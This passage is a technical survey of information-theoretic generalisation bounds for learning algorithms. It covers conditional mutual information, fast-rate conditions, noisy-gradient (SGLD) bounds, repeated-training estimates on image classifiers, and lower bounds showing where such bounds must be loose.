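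Post-processing an algorithm's output does not increase its CMI, and when several algorithms run separately on one sample, their combined CMI is at most the sum of their individual CMIs. This sum bound can fail under adaptive composition, where each algorithm also sees the earlier outputs. Steinke and Zakynthinou therefore define universal CMI, which takes the worst case over all candidate records and all joint distributions of the coins. Universal CMI composes adaptively for the same reason that MI stability does, and some of the stability conditions also bound it.

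### When CMI is finite but too large

CMI does not give a useful bound for the sample mean. Given 200 candidate values, the exact mean of the selected 100 determines which 100 were selected, because no other selection gives the same mean. CMI is therefore at its maximum of $n \log 2$, which is 69.3 nats for $n = 100$, and the bound does not shrink as $n$ grows.

The cure is again to take one record at a time. For a loss between 0 and 1,

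$$\mathrm{gen}\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{2\,I(W;B_i\mid Z_i^0,Z_i^1)},$$

where $Z_i^0$ and $Z_i^1$ are the two records in pair $i$, and the other pairs remain unknown. (Hellström and colleagues print an extra factor of $1/n$ under the root. That version would give a bound close to zero even for an algorithm that memorises its whole sample.) Knowing only one pair, an observer learns about 0.0025 nats from the sample mean about that pair's coin. A version for unbounded losses, optimised separately for each pair of values, then limits the gap to about 0.12.

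### Measuring predictions and losses instead of parameters

Like plain mutual information, CMI can be large for reasons that have no effect on the algorithm's predictions. For example, two neural networks with different weights can compute the same function.

The proof of the CMI bound uses $W$ only through the losses on the candidate records, so one can replace $W$ with something less detailed. Let $F$ be the predictions on all $2n$ candidates, $\Lambda$ the losses on them, and $\Delta$ the list of $n$ loss differences, one for each pair. By data processing, and because the coins are independent of the candidates,

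$$I(\Delta;B)\le I(\Lambda;B)\le I(\Lambda;B\mid\tilde Z)\le I(F;B\mid\tilde Z)\le I(W;B\mid\tilde Z).$$

Any of these quantities can replace CMI in the basic bound. Functional CMI is the version based on predictions, and evaluated CMI is the version based on losses. The smaller quantities give narrower guarantees. A limit on $I(W;B\mid\tilde Z)$ covers every bounded loss and any later use of the output, and a limit on $I(F;B\mid\tilde Z)$ covers every bounded loss computed from the predictions. A limit on $I(\Lambda;B)$ or $I(\Delta;B)$ covers only the loss used to calculate it.

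For the sample mean, the loss on a ghost record minus the loss on its partner has mean 0.02 and standard deviation 2, so a single difference carries only about $1/(2n^2)=0.00005$ nats of information about which record is the ghost. Applying the Donsker–Varadhan formula to one loss difference at a time gives a much tighter bound of 0.020, which equals the true gap to first order in $1/n$.

The bound can even become an equality. Take a 0-or-1 loss and an algorithm with zero sample error. If the two losses in a pair are equal, they reveal nothing about the coin. If they differ, the record with loss 1 must be the ghost, which reveals the coin completely. This happens with probability $\mathbb{E}L_\mu(W)$, so

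$$\mathbb{E}L_\mu(W)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{I(\Delta_i;B_i)}{\ln2}.$$

Hellström and colleagues credit this result to Wang and Mao. It doesn't give an analyst a new way to find the error, because calculating the information exactly requires already knowing the error. The figure of 0.020 has the same limitation, because it relies on the exact distribution of the losses.

### The square root

The bounds based on parameters are easier to calculate, but for the sample mean they get looser relative to the true gap as the sample grows. With 10,000 records, the individual-sample bound is 0.014, seventy times the true gap of 0.0002. Each record contributes about $1/(2n)$ nats of mutual information, and taking the square root gives a bound of order $1/\sqrt n$, while the true gap is of order $1/n$.

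The square root cannot be removed in general, because the gap is of order $1/\sqrt n$ when an algorithm picks the best of many coin-flipping classifiers, or the best direction in Bu and colleagues' second example. A faster rate requires an assumption that excludes such cases.

Wu, Manton and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors*, found that the square root does no harm to the sample mean if one applies the bound to a different function. Let $w^*$ be the output with the lowest population risk, and define the excess loss

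$$r(w,z)=\ell(w,z)-\ell(w^*,z).$$

Replacing $\ell$ with $r$ leaves the expected gap unchanged, because $w^*$ does not depend on the sample and so has an expected gap of zero. But $r$ varies much less. The ordinary loss $(W-Z')^2$ has a variance of about 2 for any sample size. Most of this comes from the record itself, and subtracting the loss of $w^*$ removes that part. What remains has a variance of about $4/n$. With $\sigma^2=4/n$ and $1/(2n)$ nats, the bound is

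$$\sqrt{2\cdot\frac4n\cdot\frac1{2n}}=\frac2n.$$

Wu and colleagues use a more cautious $\sigma^2$ of $8/n$ and obtain $2\sqrt2/(n-1)$, or 0.029 for $n=100$. Applying the Donsker–Varadhan formula directly to $-r/2$ gives 0.0201. This choice works well because the formula is exact for the log ratio of the two distributions, and $-r/2$ is very nearly that log ratio.

### When a faster rate holds

To cover other problems, Wu and colleagues require two constants $\eta>0$ and $0<c\le1$ that do not depend on $n$ and satisfy

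$$\ln\mathbb{E}\,e^{-\eta r(W,Z')}\le-c\,\eta\,\mathbb{E}\,r(W,Z'),$$

where $Z'$ is independent of $W$. They call this the $(\eta,c)$-central condition. It means that the output rarely beats $w^*$ by much on a fresh record, compared with how much worse it is on average. Putting $-\eta r$ into the Donsker–Varadhan formula for each record and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}L_\mu(W)-L_\mu(w^*)\le\frac1c\,\mathbb{E}\big(L_S(W)-L_S(w^*)\big)+\frac{1}{c\,\eta\,n}\sum_{i=1}^nI(W;Z_i).$$

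The first term on the right is never positive for an algorithm that minimises the sample risk. The second term has no square root, so the excess risk is of order $1/n$ if the individual terms are. For the sample mean, the corresponding bound on the gap is about $7/n$ with the paper's values of $\eta=1/8$ and $c=1/2$. Values of $\eta$ closer to $1/2$, with smaller $c$, bring the bound near the true gap of $2/n$.

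The condition follows from an older one, the Bernstein condition, which for some constant $K$ requires

$$\mathbb{E}\,r(W,Z')^2\le K\,\mathbb{E}\,r(W,Z').$$

Suppose the labels in a classification problem match the best classifier's predictions except for a random 10 per cent. Wherever another classifier disagrees with the best one, it is wrong 90 per cent of the time, so its excess loss is 1 with probability 0.9 and $-1$ with probability 0.1. The mean square is then 1 and the mean is 0.8, so their ratio is $K=1.25$. Wu and colleagues' result allows $c=1/2$ and $\eta=0.557$. For an algorithm that minimises the sample error on 10,000 records, with information totalling 10 nats, the excess risk is at most 0.0036, compared with 0.0224 under the square-root bound.

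If the labels are fair coin tosses, every classifier is equally good. The excess loss then has mean zero but a nonzero mean square, so the Bernstein condition fails for every $K$. In intermediate cases, the mean on the right of the condition is raised to a power between 0 and 1, which gives rates between $1/\sqrt n$ and $1/n$.

The condition concerns the excess loss. When Wu and colleagues instead impose it on the loss itself, for the sample mean and with constants that do not depend on $n$, the bound no longer tends to zero. But if $w^*$ has zero loss on every record, the loss and the excess loss are equal, which is why the bounds for algorithms with zero sample error need no square root.

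A bound with a faster rate is not always smaller. Hellström and colleagues report a bound derived by stochastic chaining, a method that approximates the output more and more finely. For the sample mean, this bound is $13/n$, which has the correct rate but is still 0.13 at $n=100$.

| Bound for the sample mean, $n=100$ | Information in nats | Limit on the expected gap |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sample, Xu and Raginsky | Infinite | None |
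| CMI with all pairs known | 69.3 in total | Does not shrink with $n$ |
| Individual-sample, ordinary loss | 0.0050 per record | 0.143 |
| CMI with one pair known | 0.0025 per pair | About 0.12 |
| Central condition, Wu and colleagues' constants | 0.0050 per record | 0.070 |
| Individual-sample, excess loss, Wu and colleagues' constants | 0.0050 per record | 0.029 |
| Individual-sample, excess loss, direct calculation | 0.0050 per record | 0.0201 |
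| Loss differences | 0.00005 per pair | 0.020 |
| True gap | | 0.02 |

The conditions for the fast-rate bounds depend on the unknown population, so an analyst can use these bounds only with some reason to believe the conditions hold. In the classification example, knowing that the label noise is limited would be enough.

### One family of bounds

In 2026, *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* showed that most of the bounds above are special cases of a single construction. The construction starts with $n+m$ candidate records, divides them into $k$ equal blocks, and leaves out $m/k$ randomly chosen records from each block. The algorithm receives the remaining $n$. When $m=k=n$, each block is a pair and the construction gives the CMI bound for one pair at a time. As $m$ tends to infinity, $k=1$ gives Xu and Raginsky's bound and $k=n$ gives the individual-sample bound,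 at least when the loss is bounded and the algorithm has finitely many possible outputs.

For a single block and a loss between 0 and 1, the bound is

$$\mathrm{gen}\le\sqrt{\frac C2\Big(\frac1n+\frac1m\Big)I(W;U\mid\hat Z)},$$

where $\hat Z$ is the set of candidates, $U$ identifies those the algorithm received, and $C$ is close to 1 when $n$ is large. Raising $m$ reduces the factor in front of the information. But it also gives the output more possible selections to distinguish, so the information can grow, and with infinitely many candidates it may be infinite again.

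Leave-one-out CMI is the other extreme, with $m=1$. It takes much less computation than the paired version because there are only $n+1$ possible selections instead of $2^n$, but the factor in front no longer shrinks with $n$. Suppose the records are fair bits, the output is their mean, and the loss is squared. Someone who knows all $n+1$ bits can tell from the mean of $n$ of them whether the missing one was 0 or 1. As $n$ grows, the information therefore tends to $\ln2$ and the bound to 0.59, while the true gap is $1/(2n)$.

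The paper gives two ways to tighten these bounds. The first is to choose block sizes between the extremes. In simulations for the mean of normal records, blocks of three candidates with one left out gave a tighter bound than either the individual-sample bound or the paired one. The second is to assume that only one candidate is known instead of a whole block. This cannot increase the information, and it makes the leave-one-out bound for bits tend to zero. For algorithms that ignore the order of their records, the number of blocks then makes no difference, so only $m$ is left to choose. For sample means, these changes improve the constant, but the bounds still shrink only as $1/\sqrt n$.

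For a 0-or-1 loss, the paper goes further and extends the equality for algorithms with zero sample error to any algorithm that ignores the order of its records. Let $a$ be the expected sample error, $b$ the expected population error, and $H$ the entropy of a coin with the given probability of heads. With $m=n$,

$$H\Big(\frac{a+b}2\Big)-\frac{H(a)+H(b)}2=I(\Lambda_j;T_j),$$

where $\Lambda_j$ is the loss on any one candidate and $T_j$ records whether the algorithm received it. A sample error of 5 per cent and a population error of 10 per cent correspond to 0.0046 nats. An analyst who knew the sample error, and could limit the information to 0.0046 nats, would therefore get a bound of exactly 10 per cent on the population error. The square-root bound would give 14.6 per cent.

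No better conversion from this information to the population error is possible. But the two error rates completely determine the information, so the equality is only useful if the information can be bounded in some other way, such as from the design of the algorithm.

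## Computing the bounds for trained neural networks

Computing an information-theoretic bound on a network's generalisation gap requires a value for $I(S;W)$, which nobody can measure directly. *Slicing Mutual Information Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks* (2024) notes that even if each of $d$ weights is rounded to a single bit, there are $2^d$ possible weight vectors, too many to estimate their probabilities from training runs. The paper's method trains only within a random low-dimensional subspace of the weights, which lowers both the gap and the bound but raises the test error.

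Two other approaches leave the network as it is. One adds noise during training and calculates how much information can pass through the noise. The other trains the network many times and measures how well its predictions reveal which records it was trained on.

### The cost of a noisy update

Gradient descent moves the weights repeatedly in the direction that most reduces the training loss, usually computed on a small group of records called a minibatch. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds normal noise to every step:

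$$W_t=W_{t-1}-\eta_t g_t+\sqrt{\frac{2\eta_t}{\gamma_t}}\;\xi_t.$$

Here $g_t$ is the average gradient on the minibatch, $\eta_t$ the learning rate, $\gamma_t$ the inverse temperature and $\xi_t$ a vector of independent standard normal variables.

Pensia, Jog and Loh (2018), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms*, bounded the information for algorithms of this kind, assuming that no gradient is longer than some limit $G$. The final weights contain no more information than the whole sequence $W_1,\dots,W_T$, and the chain rule splits the information in that sequence into one term per step. Given the earlier weights, all that $W_t$ can reveal about the sample is a shift of length at most $\eta_tG$, hidden by noise of variance $v_t$ in each of $d$ coordinates. Such a channel carries at most

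$$\frac d2\ln\Big(1+\frac{\eta_t^2G^2}{d\,v_t}\Big)\le\frac{\eta_t^2G^2}{2v_t}$$

nats. For SGLD, $v_t=2\eta_t/\gamma_t$, so one step costs at most $\gamma_t\eta_tG^2/4$. Adding up the steps gives, for a 0-or-1 error,

$$|\mathrm{gen}|\le\sqrt{\frac{G^2}{8n}\sum_{t=1}^T\gamma_t\eta_t}.$$

The channel limit holds for any distribution of the sample, so it also applies to the conditional terms. Pensia and colleagues also assume that the choice of minibatch does not depend on the current weights. The argument above does not require this assumption, because the noise at each step is drawn independently of whatever produced the gradient.

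The bound grows with the number of steps because each step uses the sample again, and the theorem adds up the information about the sample that all the intermediate weights reveal. The bound therefore also applies to the average of the weights over the run, or to any other function of them. But if only the final weights are released, later noise may erase what earlier steps revealed, and the bound doesn't account for this.

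Suppose a network trains on 10,000 records for 100 epochs (passes through the data) with minibatches of 100 records, a learning rate of 0.01, an inverse temperature of 100 and $G=1$. Each of the 10,000 steps adds 0.25 nats, for a total of 2,500 nats, so the expected gap is at most 0.35. If the total stayed at 2,500 nats, Xu and Raginsky's tail bound would require about ten million records to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 with 95 per cent probability.

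With 200,000 weights, the noise vector added at each step in this example is about 6.3 units long, while the gradient moves the weights by at most 0.01. Noise of about the same length as the gradient hides much less. Pensia and colleagues consider noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 1 and added to the gradient, which gives a limit of $d\ln(1+G)$ nats per step, or about 139,000 for this network.

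A falling learning rate slows the growth. If $\eta_t=1/t$, $G=1$ and the inverse temperature $\gamma_t$ is 2, the total over all steps grows only as $\ln T$, and the bound on the generalisation gap after a million steps is 0.019. At that temperature, however, the weights hardly respond to the data. The growth is also slower if each record is used in only one step, because the record is then independent of all the weights before that step. *Generalization Bounds for Noisy Iterative Algorithms Using Properties of Additive Noise Channels* (2021) analyses this case.

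### Forecasting the gradient

Most of the information in a gradient is common to all the records, and common information does not cause overfitting. The bound in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates* (Negrea, Haghifam and colleagues, 2019) therefore counts only the part of the gradient that cannot be predicted from the other records.

In the version that works best, an imaginary forecaster knows every record but one, and also knows the composition of every minibatch. If the minibatch does not contain the missing record, the forecaster can calculate the gradient exactly, and the step costs nothing. If it does, the forecaster substitutes the average gradient of the known records. Let $\zeta_t$ be the resulting error in the minibatch gradient, which Negrea and colleagues call the incoherence. The real update and the forecast are normal distributions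 with the same variance and with means $\eta_t\zeta_t$ apart, so the KL divergence is

$$\frac{\eta_t^2\|\zeta_t\|^2}{2v_t}=\frac{\gamma_t\eta_t\|\zeta_t\|^2}{4}.$$

(The paper gives half this amount, which makes its final bounds too small by a factor of $\sqrt2$.) For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected gap is at most the average of $\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the sum of the full amounts over the run.

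In the example, suppose each record's gradient differs from the average by a vector of length 1. The missing record appears once per epoch and makes up a hundredth of its minibatch, so the incoherence is 0.01. A hundred such steps contribute 0.0025 nats in total, which gives a bound of 0.035, a tenth of the earlier one.

| Inverse temperature | Pensia and colleagues | Forecast from the other records | Gibbs algorithm |
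|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.035 | 0.0025 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The last column shows what would happen if training with small steps ran long enough for the weights to reach their long-run distribution. This distribution would be close to a Gibbs distribution, whose bound is $\gamma/(4n)$ for a training loss between 0 and 1, regardless of the number of steps. Negrea and colleagues doubt that SGLD reaches this distribution in practice.

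In Negrea and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers, the squared incoherence was 100 to 10,000 times smaller than the squared length of the gradient, which would shrink a bound of this form by a factor of 10 to 100. Haghifam (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Generalization in Machine Learning*, describes the resulting bounds as the first non-vacuous ones for SGLD on modern data sets and networks. But they were tightest at small learning rates and inverse temperatures, and Negrea and colleagues acknowledge that these settings make it difficult to reach a very low training error.

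A later version, also in Haghifam's thesis, uses the paired records of CMI. The forecaster is given both records in each pair and predicts from the weights so far which one is used for training. Once this prediction is reliable, further training steps add little to the bound.

### Training without added noise

Ordinary stochastic gradient descent has no noise term, so $v_t=0$ and every bound above is infinite. Pensia and colleagues state that their theorem does not cover it. The random order of the minibatches cannot replace the noise, because it allows only finitely many possible final weights, and changing one record usually changes which weights are possible.

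Some proofs add noise to the weights only in the analysis. The noisy copy of the weights has finite information about the training data, and an extra term accounts for the change in loss that the noise causes. That term is small when the loss is nearly flat around the final weights. *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms* (Harutyunyan, Raginsky and colleagues, 2021) adds the imaginary noise to the predictions instead. Let $q$ be the typical (root-mean-square) change in the prediction on a training record when a fresh record replaces it, and suppose the loss changes by at most $\rho$ times the change in prediction. For a single numerical prediction, the paper's bound on the expected gap is $2\sqrt{2\rho q}$. With $\rho q=0.01$ this is 0.28, about 28 times the bound of $\rho q$ that the swapping identity gives without information theory.

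### Measuring information by repeated training

Harutyunyan and colleagues' main method treats training as a black box. It works for any algorithm, with or without noise, and carries out the paired construction behind CMI with real data:

1. Draw the $n$ pairs, toss the coins, train the network on the selected records, and record its predictions on all $2n$.
2. Repeat the training with the same pairs and new coins, typically 30 or 40 times.
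3. For each pair, count how often each combination of coin and predictions occurred, and calculate the mutual information from these frequencies.
4. Insert the results in the bound, and average over several sets of pairs if possible.

The bound uses functional CMI, one pair at a time:

$$|\mathrm{gen}|\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}_{\tilde Z}\sqrt{2\,I^{\tilde Z}(F_i;B_i)},$$

where $F_i$ is the two predictions on pair $i$, $B_i$ is the coin, and the superscript means that the pairs stay fixed while the information is calculated. With two classes, $F_i$ has only four possible values. Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that grouping several pairs together never tightens the bound, so the version that is easiest to compute is also the best of its family.

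Training can be fully deterministic. The predictions on one pair still vary between runs because the coins for the other pairs change the rest of the training set.

### Results on image classifiers

In their first experiment, Harutyunyan and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network with about 200,000 weights on images of the handwritten digits 4 and 9 from the MNIST data set. They used between 75 and 4,000 training images, with five sets of pairs and 30 runs for each set. The bound was informative even with 75 images. The results were almost unchanged when they made every layer four times as wide, which increased the number of weights to about three million. With 4,000 images, the wide network had a gap of about 1 per cent.

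They also fine-tuned ResNet-50, a large image network that had already learned from another data set, on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes. This experiment used one set of pairs and 40 runs, and the bound was about three times the gap at every sample size. The figures for 20,000 training images, including a separate experiment with SGLD, are:

| Training method | True gap | Prediction-based bound | Bound of Negrea and colleagues |
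|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient descent, 40 epochs | 0.05 | 0.16 | Does not apply |
| SGLD, after one epoch | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

With SGLD on MNIST, Negrea and colleagues' bound was tighter than the prediction-based bound for the first 12 epochs. It later rose to very high values, while the prediction-based bound stayed close to the generalisation gap. The training schedule helps to explain this, because the inverse temperature rose from 100 to its maximum of 4,000 in the fifteenth of 40 epochs. If the incoherence had stayed constant, about 84 per cent of the sum that Negrea and colleagues' bound accumulates over training would have come after that point, although test accuracy stopped improving at about epoch 16.

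Wang and Mao (2023), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds from Supersamples*, repeated these experiments with losses in place of predictions. They used five sets of 30 runs on MNIST and two sets of 40 on CIFAR-10. One of their bounds is

$$\mathbb{E}L_\mu(W)\le a+4J+4\sqrt{aJ},$$

where $a$ is the expected sample error and $J$ is the average information that the loss on one candidate reveals about its coin. In the earlier example with a sample error of 5 per cent, a population error of 10 per cent and 0.0046 nats, this gives 12.9 per cent, compared with 14.6 per cent from the square-root bound. Their best bounds on both networks also took account of how much the training losses vary, and clearly improved on the previous best bound for small training errors, by Hellström and Durisi. For SGLD, Negrea and colleagues' bound was still tighter before the fifth epoch.

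Wang and Mao also trained a linear classifier 5,000 times per setting on artificial data with five features. When the data had two fully separable classes, the variance-based bound nearly equalled the true gap. With ten overlapping classes, only the square-root bound based on loss differences stayed below 1 at every sample size in their main comparison.

For a 0-or-1 loss, the tightest obtainable value is the gap itself, by the equality in *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors*. The test problems have changed little. *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued $L_p$ Correlation $V_\alpha$* (2026) still compares its bounds on the MNIST digits 4 and 9, with five sets of pairs and 30 runs for each. *Towards the Generalization of Multi-view Learning* (2025), which studies records that come in several representations, uses the same MNIST task and a fine-tuned ResNet-50 on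 CIFAR-10.

### Errors from having few runs

Thirty runs are not many for estimating a probability distribution, and the error can go in either direction.

If the two predictions on a pair vary between runs like independent fair coins, unrelated to which record was in the training set, the true information is zero. With only 30 runs, however, chance patterns would make the pair contribute about 0.3 to the average. Harutyunyan and colleagues found that the bound was large in the early epochs, when the generalisation gap was tiny. They relate this to attacks that can identify training records even when a model generalises well, but unstable predictions and too few runs may also contribute.

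Rare errors have the opposite effect and can make the estimated bound too low. Suppose that on every pair, in 1 per cent of runs, the network misclassifies the left-out record and gets the training record right, and that the two losses are equal in all other runs. The gap is 0.01 and the exact bound is 0.118. With 30 runs per pair, about three-quarters of the pairs would show no difference, and the estimated bound would average about 0.06. A published estimate without a correction for this is therefore not a guaranteed upper bound on the gap.

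### What such a number is worth

The paired method is a poor choice for certifying one model. The CIFAR-10 experiment needed 40,000 labelled images, left half of them out of each run, and produced a bound of 16 percentage points. Testing the model from a single run on its 20,000 left-out images would measure its error to within 1.2 percentage points with 99 per cent probability. The bound also limits only an average over training sets. Harutyunyan and colleagues ran all their experiments in two to three days on 16 graphics processors.

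With loss differences, the calculation is circular even when the sample error is not zero. Let $p$ be the probability that only the left-out record in a pair is misclassified, and $r$ the probability that only the training record is. The information about the coin is then

$$(p+r)\Big(\ln2-H\Big(\frac r{p+r}\Big)\Big).$$

With $p=0.06$ and $r=0.01$, this is 0.0198 nats, and the square-root bound is 0.20. But the gap is $p-r=0.05$, so anyone who has the $p$ and $r$ needed for the bound can calculate the gap directly.

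The prediction-based results are more useful as an explanation. Bounds based on the weights were infinite or trivial for the same deterministic training runs, so most of the information in the weights must be irrelevant to the error. Widening the network had little effect, which supports this conclusion, since any bound that grows with the number of weights would have become much worse.

Pensia and colleagues' bound is weaker but closer to a certificate. If training clips gradients to a maximum norm $G$, every term in the bound is known before training starts, so computing it requires no held-out data or repeated runs. However, it limits only the average generalisation gap, and the network may learn very little at the noise levels where the bound is informative.

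Repeated training is hardly practical for large language models, because the model would have to be pretrained dozens of times on different halves of the data. Near-duplicate documents would also violate the assumption of independent records. Fine-tuning takes less compute, but the candidate records would have to be absent from the pretraining data. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) uses CMI to analyse hallucination, the production of plausible but false statements. It replaces the loss with a score for factual accuracy and derives limits on how well a model can distinguish facts from falsehoods.

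## Learning problems in which the bounds must be loose

A bound may be many times larger than the true gap only because it was calculated poorly, and the repairs above can then improve it. But in some learning problems the output of every accurate algorithm contains a lot of information about its sample, and no better calculation can reduce that information. Proving this requires a lower bound on the information that holds for every algorithm that learns.

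In such theorems, the bad population is chosen after the algorithm is fixed. The order matters because, for any single population, an algorithm that ignores its sample and always returns that population's best output is accurate and reveals nothing about the sample.

### Thresholds on a line

Thresholds are among the easiest rules to learn. Suppose some threshold labels every record correctly, and the algorithm is proper (it always returns a threshold) and consistent (it makes no errors on its sample). The learned cut-off then lies between the nearest sample points on either side of the true cut-off, so the algorithm can misclassify a fresh record only if that record falls between those two points. The fresh record must then be the closest to the true cut-off on its side among all $n+1$ records. This happens with probability at most $2/(n+1)$, or about 0.0002 for a sample of 10,000 records.

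Yet *Learners that Use Little Information* proves that, for every proper and consistent algorithm on a domain of $N$ points, some population labelled by a threshold has

$$I(S;W)\ge c\,\frac{\ln\ln N}{n^2},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. On the real line, therefore, no finite limit on the information covers all populations.

The proof is simplest for a deterministic algorithm and $N=2^k$ points. The algorithm receives a sample of $n-2$ copies of the leftmost point, labelled 0, followed by a point $i$ labelled 0 and a point $j>i$ labelled 1. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of a table is the cut-off that the algorithm returns for this sample. Because the algorithm is consistent, this cut-off lies between $i$ and $j$.

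Some row or column must then contain at least $k/2$ different cut-offs. To see why, we make the table symmetric and split the domain into two halves. Suppose a row $r$ in the lower half's table has $m$ different entries, all from the lower half, and a column $q$ in the upper half's table has $m$ different entries, all from the upper half. The entry where they cross is new to row $r$ if it belongs to the upper half, and new to column $q$ if it belongs to the lower half. Each doubling of the domain therefore adds at least one different value.

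Suppose a row $r$ has the $k/2$ different cut-offs. The bad population then puts almost all its probability on the leftmost point, puts $1/(2n-4)$ on $r$, and spreads another $1/(2n-4)$ evenly over the points whose columns hold those cut-offs. With probability of order $1/n^2$, the sample has the form used in the table. In that case the cut-off identifies one of $k/2$ equally likely points, which is $\ln(k/2)$ nats of information. The argument for a column is the same.

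The factor $1/n^2$ appears because the two rare records have to come last. If the algorithm ignores the order of its records, their positions do not matter, and the same argument gives a lower bound of about $0.09\ln(k/2)$ nats at any large sample size. This is still only 0.32 nats for 64-bit numbers, so the theorem is a concern for infinite domains but does not make the bound vacuous on a computer.

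The original paper left open whether an improper or inconsistent algorithm could reveal less information. Livni (2023), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, reports that Livni and Moran later ruled this out by showing that any algorithm that learns thresholds must reveal an unbounded amount of information.

For the threshold algorithm that copies one record, CMI is at most $\ln(2n)$ nats, whatever the size of the domain, because the excess information consists of the record's digits, which CMI does not count.

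### Convex problems and gradient descent

In stochastic convex optimisation, the output $w$ is a $d$-dimensional vector of length at most $R$. The loss is convex in $w$, and its values at two outputs differ by at most $L$ times the distance between them. The excess risk is the population risk of $w$ minus the smallest possible population risk.

For $L=R=1$, suitable algorithms reach an excess risk of $\varepsilon$ with about $1/\varepsilon^2$ records in any dimension. Other algorithms, including some that minimise the sample risk, overfit unless the sample grows with $d$. A bound based on the number of parameters cannot explain this difference, so the problem looks like a natural test for bounds that depend on the algorithm.

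Stability of the loss passes the test. For gradient descent with $T$ steps of size $\eta$, a 2020 result by Bassily, Feldman, Guzmán and Talwar gives

$$\mathrm{gen}\le4L^2\eta\Big(\sqrt T+\frac Tn\Big).$$

With $L=1$, $T=2n^2$ and $\eta=1/(n\sqrt{5n})$, the bound is $6.1/\sqrt n$. For 10,000 records this is 0.061, and stopping after $T$ steps adds less than 0.006 to the excess risk.

Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022), in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*, asked whether information could give the same rate. They first adapted the standard bounds to this setting, where

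$$\mathrm{gen}\le LR\sqrt{\frac{2I(S;W)}{n}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathrm{gen}\le LR\sqrt{\frac{8\,\mathrm{CMI}}{n}}.$$

They then constructed a problem on which both bounds fail for gradient descent with exactly these settings. Each record is a list of $d=1.5\,n^22^n$ independent fair bits, and the loss is

$$\sum_{j=1}^d z_jw_j^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^d z_jw_j+\max\{0,w_1,\dots,w_d\},$$

with a very small $\lambda$. Call a coordinate "bad" if all $n$ training records have a 0 there. Each coordinate is bad with probability $2^{-n}$, so there are about $1.5n^2$ bad ones. On the other coordinates, the first two terms keep the weight close to zero. On a bad coordinate those terms vanish from the sample risk and only the maximum acts, pushing down one weight at a time by $\eta$. Within $2n^2$ steps, gradient descent has set every bad weight to $-\eta$, so the final weights list the bad coordinates.

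That list reveals which record in each pair is the training record. The training record has a 0 in all the bad coordinates, while the ghost record would need about $1.5n^2$ zeros by chance to match it. CMI is therefore of order $n$, and the CMI bound does not shrink as the sample grows. $I(S;W)$ is even larger, of order $n^3$. The true gap is only of order $1/\sqrt n$, in line with the stability bound.

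Adding imaginary noise to the weights in the proof, as some analyses of neural networks do, does not help. Normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate moves the weights by about $\sigma\sqrt d$, so $\sigma$ must be well below $1/\sqrt d$ to leave the loss nearly unchanged. With 100 records there are about $2\times10^{34}$ coordinates, and $1/\sqrt d$ is about $7\times10^{-18}$. The bad weights have size 0.0004, so noise this small cannot mask them. Haghifam and colleagues prove that the bound stays above a constant for every $\sigma$, even one chosen with full knowledge of the population. Individual-sample bounds, bounds based on the losses and PAC-Bayes bounds fail on similar constructions.

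### Information that grows with the dimension

This result concerns one algorithm in exponentially many dimensions. Livni proved a lower bound for every accurate algorithm on a much simpler problem. The records are vectors with independent coordinates equal to $\pm1/\sqrt d$, and the loss is $\|w-z\|^2$. The best output is the population mean $\bar\mu$, and the excess risk of any output is its squared distance from $\bar\mu$.

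Overfitting is hardly possible in this problem. The generalisation gap equals $2\langle w,\bar Z-\bar\mu\rangle$, where $\bar Z$ is the sample mean. If the output $w$ always has length at most 1, the average gap is therefore at most $2/\sqrt n$ for any algorithm and any dimension.

The information is large all the same. If an algorithm needs $n$ records to reach an expected excess risk of $\varepsilon<1/54$ on every population, then some population has

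$$I(S;W)\ge\sum_{i=1}^nI(W;Z_i)\ge c\,\frac{d}{\varepsilon^5n^6},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The constant in the proof is about $3\times10^{-29}$, so the theorem matters for how the information grows and not for its size in any real problem. With $n$ and $\varepsilon$ fixed, it grows in proportion to the dimension.

The proof uses a fingerprinting lemma, a tool from research on privacy attacks. Consider one coordinate as a coin with outcomes $Z_i=\pm1$ and mean $P$, where $P$ is uniform between $-1/3$ and $1/3$. Every estimate $\hat P$ in that interval computed from $n$ tosses satisfies

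$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1-9P^2}{9-9P^2}(\hat P-P)\sum_{i=1}^n(Z_i-P)+(\hat P-P)^2\Big]\ge\frac1{27}.$$

An estimate that ignores the tosses makes the first term zero, so it must have a large squared error. If the average squared error is less than $1/54$, the first term must exceed $1/54$, so the estimate correlates with the chance fluctuations of its sample. Livni shows that a correlation of $\beta$ between suitably scaled variables requires at least $\beta^4/8$ nats of information. The coordinates of a record are independent, so their contributions to this information add.

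Rounding the output to a grid reduces accuracy only slightly and limits the information to order $d\ln n$ nats, but the resulting bound is still of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, up to logarithmic factors, so the output's precision is not what makes the bound loose in this case. One can prove the same rate for all outputs at once without using information theory.

The sample mean shows how much the choice of scale contributes to the failure. With $n=100$ records of $d=10{,}000$ fair signs each, the true gap is $2/n=0.02$, the same as for the mean of normal records in one dimension. Each coordinate of the output carries about $1/(2n)$ nats about the same coordinate of a given record, so the whole output carries about $d/(2n)=50$ nats about each record. The loss ranges from 0 to 4, so $\sigma=2$ and the individual-sample bound is 20.

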